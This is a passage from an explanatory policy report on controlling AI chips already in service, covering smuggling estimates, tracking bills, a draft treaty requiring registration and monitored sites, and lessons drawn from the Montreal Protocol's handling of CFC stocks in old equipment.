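In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing.

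Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's stock. Because it is software, it could also cover chips that a customer bought earlier. But the requirement is a condition Nvidia sets for its customers, and a company that buys smuggled chips has no contract with Nvidia to lose.

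### Chips outside the records

Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is 0.5 to 7 per cent of the world total of 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, and the tenfold range shows how little people outside the smuggling trade know about its size.

Court cases support at least the lower end. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That would buy about 80,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. The charges are unproven, and the buyers may not have received all the chips. American prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over alleged smuggling.

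Nvidia disputes the scale of the diversion. It told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" next to the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026, in Spanish). Even if Nvidia is right about China's total capacity, the missing chips could still matter, because 100,000 H100s in one place could train a large model.

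Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give the government some record of chips after they arrive. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

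### Proposals for the existing stock

The most detailed plan for chips already in service is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead. They cite the American law that implemented the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for restricting private industry to meet a treaty commitment.

#### Declare and register

The draft would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to locate all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

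The threshold follows from a limit on training. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. An H100 in realistic use does about 989 trillion operations a second, so

$$\text{Days needed} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{number of chips} \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400}$$

With 16 chips, a run of that size takes two years. The authors combine these times with how quickly they expect governments to find clusters of each size:

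| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Satellites can spot the largest sites by their size, heat and power lines. To find clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, governments would depend on sales records, inspections and informers. Under the proposed timetable, the smallest covered clusters would be registered in the second year, long after the treaty's 120-day deadline, so some countries would probably start out in breach.

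The American threshold for remote access is much higher. A Chinese company can rent about 750 H100s abroad without a licence, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 15 days.

The 16-chip limit would also become too lenient over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, 16 old H100s could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

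*Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 essay by Anthony Aguirre, would have those in charge of AI hardware report to their own government and to a new international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, how much AI computation they perform. Later, the hardware itself would send the figures to the agency. This would be difficult with chips designed without such a system.

#### Move them to monitored sites

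Under the MIRI draft, a large data centre could stay where it is, under the same owner, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing AI models. The draft suggests that the US government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property in return for compensation.

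#### Update the software

Modern AI chips have security features that could support location tracking after an update to their firmware (built-in software). Scher and colleagues treat this only as a supplement, because owners can refuse the update and a determined government could probably defeat the tracking. They suggest bundling the tracking with security fixes that owners want. They adopt an estimate that more secure controls on the chip itself would take two to five years to develop, and they hope governments could then retrofit the chips they had already located in another one or two years.

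The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which anyone operating an advanced chip would need a licence, and the chip would have to verify it before going online. Chips already in service have nothing in them that checks for a licence, so Foster's proposal would also depend on owners installing an update or on inspectors checking sites.

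#### Buy them

Governments could pay owners to hand over their chips, or offer cheap electricity to those who move them to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues suggest buying broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. Buying the whole stock of 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost about $470 to $625 billion. A buyout is therefore more realistic for small owners than for the five companies that own most of the chips.

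#### Why not ignore the old chips?

Scher and colleagues argue that even if new production soon dwarfs the existing stock, the danger depends on the "absolute number of unmonitored chips", not on their share of the total. A few thousand hidden chips could support a banned training run, however many others governments were monitoring. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

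They also considered destroying the chips. A country that left the treaty with its data centres intact might build a dangerous AI quickly, whereas rebuilding the chips and factories from nothing could take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspections to reveal a breach early enough for other countries to stop it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

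## How far the ozone case applies to AI chips

The MIRI draft would keep existing chips running under inspection, whereas the Montreal Protocol let owners keep CFC equipment without inspection. Writers who cite the ozone treaty as a model for AI rarely discuss this difference, because they are mostly interested in the treaty's limits on new production.

### Published comparisons

Nuclear treaties are a common model for AI governance, particularly in proposals for safety standards and inspections, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Work on AI governance usually mentions the ozone treaty only briefly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the conditions that made the treaty work: scientists agreed on the risk, industry had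 alternatives, and developing countries received money and technology.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) comes closest to addressing old equipment. He proposes that new AI chips have a built-in way to prove to an outside body how their owners use them. Legacy chips, those sold before such a rule, would lack this feature and stay in use for years. Gomes calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one", because the Montreal Protocol also tolerated a transition while it controlled new production. He argues that rules need only cover "the margin of new compute", and the uncovered share will then shrink.

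The ozone case is a weaker precedent for AI chips than it sounds. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set no date for retiring old equipment, so the transition for equipment never ended. CFC-11 is still escaping from foam about 30 years after developed countries stopped making the chemical.

No published work appears to discuss banks in connection with AI chips, so probably nobody has yet criticised the comparison made here. Critics have attacked the broader analogy between ozone and AI. Tom Dlal, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies made CFCs in very few plants and could easily switch to substitutes. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated in a handful of companies. Dlal's point is fair, but the advantages he lists all concern production, and governments that had them still collected very little of the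 gas in old equipment.

There is also more money at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher put the CFC market of the 1980s at about $10 billion and Nvidia's value at $4 trillion. Those figures aren't comparable, because one is a year's sales and the other is a company's share value, but Scher guessed that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Owners of AI chips also have more to lose, because the chips have no close substitute, while someone who gives up a CFC refrigerator can buy another kind that cools nearly as well.

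### When old chips stop mattering, and when they don't

Gomes's argument holds only if new chips outnumber the old ones. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power when a rule takes effect, and owners retire 15 per cent of their chips each year. After five years, about 44 units remain (100 × 0.85⁵).

Now suppose manufacturers add 100 registered units at the end of each year, and these also retire at 15 per cent. After five years the registered chips total 100 + 85 + 72 + 61 + 52, or about 371 units, and

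$$\text{Legacy share} = \frac{44}{44 + 371} \approx 11\%$$

The share depends on how many new chips the rule allows:

| Years after the rule | Legacy units left | Share if 100 units are added a year | Share if 15 are added | Share if production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85 | 46% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 61 | 19% | 61% | 100% |
| 5 | 44 | 11% | 44% | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 4% | 20% | 100% |

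Adding 15 units a year only replaces what owners retire, so the total stays at 100.

A government that wants to know where most computing power is can therefore register new chips and wait for legacy chips to become a small share of the total. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, that share would be about 0.1 per cent after five years. This approach wouldn't work for a government that caps new chips, because legacy chips would still provide much or all of the total. Similarly, CFC banks became the main source of emissions because the production limits worked.

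The 15 per cent rate would probably fall under a strict cap, because owners would keep old chips longer. If they kept every chip until it failed, Meta's failure data imply that at least 62 of the 100 units would be left after five years.

Even a small hidden share could also be a large number of chips. If owners hid 1 per cent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, about 67,000 would still work after five years at the 15 per cent annual failure rate. If they were run together in one place, they could do 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the MIRI draft, in about four hours.

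Researchers disagree about whether the share or the absolute number of untracked chips matters. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use better AI to defend against weaker systems. Governments would then need to control only the leading developers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, shares the MIRI draft's concern about the absolute number.

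Aarne and Petrie's argument is stronger while the stock of controlled chips keeps growing. Under a ban on new chips, or a limit on training like the one in the MIRI draft, the leaders would stop extending their lead, and Barnett's concern would matter more.

### Gas does harm by leaking, chips by being used

CFC-12 harms the ozone layer when it escapes, however the owner uses the refrigerator, whereas a chip does harm only through what someone runs on it. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) cautions that "Compute is not harm" in discussing a similar comparison with carbon. An idle chip is harmless, and a monitored one can keep doing useful work, so governments have an alternative to destroying chips. They never had that alternative with refrigerant, which can leak until someone destroys it.

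But a bank can do only a limited amount of harm, because each kilogram of CFC-12 can reach the stratosphere only once and the bank shrinks as it leaks. The harm from a chip has no such limit, because the chip can do one training run after another, and better algorithms increase what it can do. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, the 44 units left after five years could do what would take about 10,700 units today, so the danger from the remaining chips would grow even as owners retired others.

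Old chips would become a much harder problem if someone trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, so small clusters that could never have trained it would then need monitoring too. The gas in a household refrigerator was different, because nothing made in a factory elsewhere was going to make it more harmful.

### Chips need no refill

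A leaking CFC machine eventually needed more gas, so governments could control old machines through servicing. Chips use electricity but no other supply that a regulator could cut off. In this respect they are more like halon fire systems, for which the EU set a removal date.

Large clusters do need maintenance, though. Meta's training run stopped about eight times a day. Operators replace memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling parts, and they update firmware and drivers (the software that lets a computer use the chip). Manufacturers supply many of these parts and updates, so a government could order them to serve only owners who had registered their chips. This would put pressure on big operators, but a small cluster could probably run for years without help from the manufacturer.

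Regulators could also make chips depend on something like refills. Under an operating licence, a chip would need a permission code that expires, and it would slow down or stop if nobody renewed the code. Gomes notes that chips could check such licences offline, so an inspector could deliver the renewal by hand to a military site without an internet connection. He proposes a milder version, in which a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capability but keep running.

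Chips already in service don't have such locks. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers can't yet build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about treaty proposals, which require on-chip metering and proofs of compliance that aren't yet good enough.

Some chips already in service might be retrofitted with monitoring hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests replacing a component beside the processor, such as the network controller, with one that contains this hardware. An attacker could detach the new component more easily than circuits inside the chip, so it might need a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, argues that the security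 of today's chips can't be trusted and that moving them to declared sites is the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles".

### Few large owners, many small ones

TEAP sorted banks by the effort needed to collect the gas and put only about 30 per cent in the easiest category. Five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a much larger share of the chip stock is easy to collect. Scher notes that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town.

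Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find nearly all data-centre chips, because manufacturers have sales records and export rules already require owners to keep records too. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how many chips governments could not quickly locate. Barnett thinks governments may refuse to let anyone track chips at military sites, and even a government that had declared all its chips would struggle to prove it to a rival.

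Small owners of AI chips matter less than small owners of CFC equipment did. A hundred grams of CFC-12 does the same damage wherever it leaks, so leaks from millions of household refrigerators add up. A few chips in each of a thousand offices don't add up in this way unless their owners can combine them in one training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore recommends leaving small-scale computing out of the rules, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips.

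The exemption could become a mistake if distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, gets more efficient. Barnett notes that leading AI companies continue to publish research on this kind of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that pooled gaming chips would cause major problems for inspectors, but that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool.

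People also have far more reason to move chips than refrigerators. At the highest American retail price of 1996, the CFC-12 in a household refrigerator was worth about $9, so nobody had much reason to take a refrigerator for its gas. A single H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Halon is a better guide, since owners and thieves removed cylinders from old ships once the gas became valuable. A register of chip locations would similarly go out of date as chips were moved, unless inspectors kept checking it.

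### Chip use leaves no global trace

Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 production because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, so a few remote stations can measure the total from all sources. No instrument measures the world's computing this way. Heat and power use can reveal a large data centre, but not reliably what its chips are doing. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a competent operator might disguise them.

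The air measurements were also slow. Scientists took about six years to report the rise in CFC-11 emissions, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in three hours.

CFC-11 emissions fell once the illegal production stopped, but governments gain nothing by acting after a training run has finished. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and according to Barnett, nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments would therefore have to find hidden chips before anyone used them.

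### Five lessons from the ozone record

#### Count the stock at the start

Because the treaty's accounts left out gas in equipment, estimates of how much CFC the equipment held once differed by a factor of about six, and illegal CFC-11 production was harder to prove.

Governments could count chips far more accurately, especially before owners resell them. Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration, because a register costs little and would let governments extend oversight later if small clusters turned out to be dangerous. They would also have inspectors check registered chips at random. Suppose an owner has secretly sold 500 registered chips, and inspectors check one chip in every 200. The chance that they pick at least one of the missing chips is

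$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 92\%$$

Random checks work well against owners who sell registered chips, but they can't find chips that nobody registered. Owners who expect registration to lead to confiscation have a reason not to register. Honest companies would spend little on reporting, but a list of every cluster would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. If governments left military sites off the list to protect them, rivals would have less reason to trust the count.

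#### Pay for recovery early

Much of the easily collected CFC escaped before governments began paying to destroy it.

The argument for acting early is weaker for chips. Ozone-depleting gas does its damage when it escapes, but a chip that breaks down can do no more harm, so a government that waits has fewer old chips to deal with. The better reason to act early is that chips spread. Barnett thinks wide proliferation may be effectively irreversible, partly because smuggled chips have no formal records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that manufacturers are making growing numbers of chips without monitoring hardware, so each year of delay adds to the stock that governments would have to retrofit.

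Early funding could buy out small owners, who are the hardest to monitor. Buying 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the 2025 price would cost $4.7 billion to $6.2 billion, seven to nine times the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029.

A buyout could easily backfire while factories are still selling chips, because owners could spend the money on newer ones. The promise of a buyer would also encourage people to hold chips until the price rose, as carbon credits can do with old refrigerant. Until there is a cap on new chips, retrofits and monitored sites would probably be a better use of the money.

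#### Expect false "old stock" labels

An exemption for chips already in service would give sellers a reason to pass off new chips as old, just as smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled.

False labels should be easier to detect on chips than on ozone-depleting substances, because chips have serial numbers and a model that first went on sale in 2027 can't pass as stock from 2024. The main risk is with models made both before and after the cut-off date. Governments could close the register of legacy chips on that date and compare it with manufacturers' production records.

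Sellers can still forge documents. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

Owners could also report a working chip as scrapped and then sell it. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed chips with built-in monitoring to a trusted facility for verified destruction, and governments could require the same for legacy chips.

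A closed register would be harsh on honest owners who missed the deadline or bought second-hand chips without proper papers. The California recycler who blamed the EPA for unanswered petitions shows that such disputes can end up in court. A grace period would help these owners, but it would also give smugglers time to register their chips.

#### Set an end date for servicing

The European ban on CFC refills probably retired leaking machines sooner than the American rules did, but the evidence for this is weak because there are no comparable figures.

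The equivalent for chips would be a date after which manufacturers could supply parts and updates only for registered chips at monitored sites. The cost to owners would depend heavily on the date. If a company bought 1,000 H100s for $31 million in 2025 and spread the cost evenly over five or six years, the chips would still be worth about $19 million to $21 million on its books after two years. After six years their book value would be zero, and losing support would cost the company only what the chips could still earn. A long notice period would make the rule much cheaper for owners, but it would also give them longer to stock up on spare parts or strip them from other machines.

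Cutting off updates would also make data centres easier to break into, a drawback that cutting off refrigerant did not have. Thieves could then steal AI models as well as customer data. Governments could exempt security fixes from the ban, but owners want these more than most other updates, so the exemption would weaken the threat of losing service.

#### Keep a reserve for critical users

Airlines will probably need halon long after the available stock runs out, yet people have been destroying usable halon to earn carbon credits. Hospitals, power grids and emergency services that relied on AI could face a similar shortage of replacement chips if governments ended production.

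A reserve of chips would be easier to manage than a halon reserve. Halon has to be on board the aircraft, but chips can serve users over a network, so governments could guarantee critical users time at monitored data centres without giving them any hardware. Barnett recommends cloud access over direct sales for small buyers in general, because it keeps the chips in a few large sites. Governments could also copy the 1992 test for essential uses and refuse to allow new production while existing chips can meet the need.

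Governments would probably disagree about which users count as critical, and armed forces would be among the first to claim a share of the reserve. The reserve could give every government an excuse to keep unmonitored AI chips for military use. Rivals would fear those chips most, whereas one country's military halon stocks do not threaten other countries militarily.

### Stockpiling before a deadline

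Each of these rules would give people notice, which they could use to stockpile. American companies stockpiled CFCs before production ended, even though the government taxed the stocks. Barnett expects that governments might also stockpile chips before a ban to keep some outside the rules.

Ordinary growth alone would weaken a ban announced a year in advance. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the 100 legacy units would become 330 before the ban took effect. With 15 per cent retired each year after that, 146 would remain five years later, more than on the day of the announcement.

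The 1987 treaty contains a partial solution. It froze halon production at its 1986 level. That year had ended before governments signed, so no country could raise its limit by making more. A chip rule could likewise exempt only the chips each owner had before the rule was announced. This would require reliable records of those holdings, which is another reason to start counting chips early.

A baseline set in the past would also favour countries that already have chips. Gomes cites research that found cloud data centres offering AI chips in only 30 countries. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar inequality by giving developing countries later deadlines, and China's CFC output rose almost tenfold in the decade after 1986. A similar grace period for chips would add to the legacy stock that the other rules are meant to limit.

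Old chips would matter again if an agreement ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end. He warns that if an AI agreement had a fixed expiry date, developers could use the time before it to prepare. Chips kept at monitored sites would be ready to use on the first day after expiry. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.
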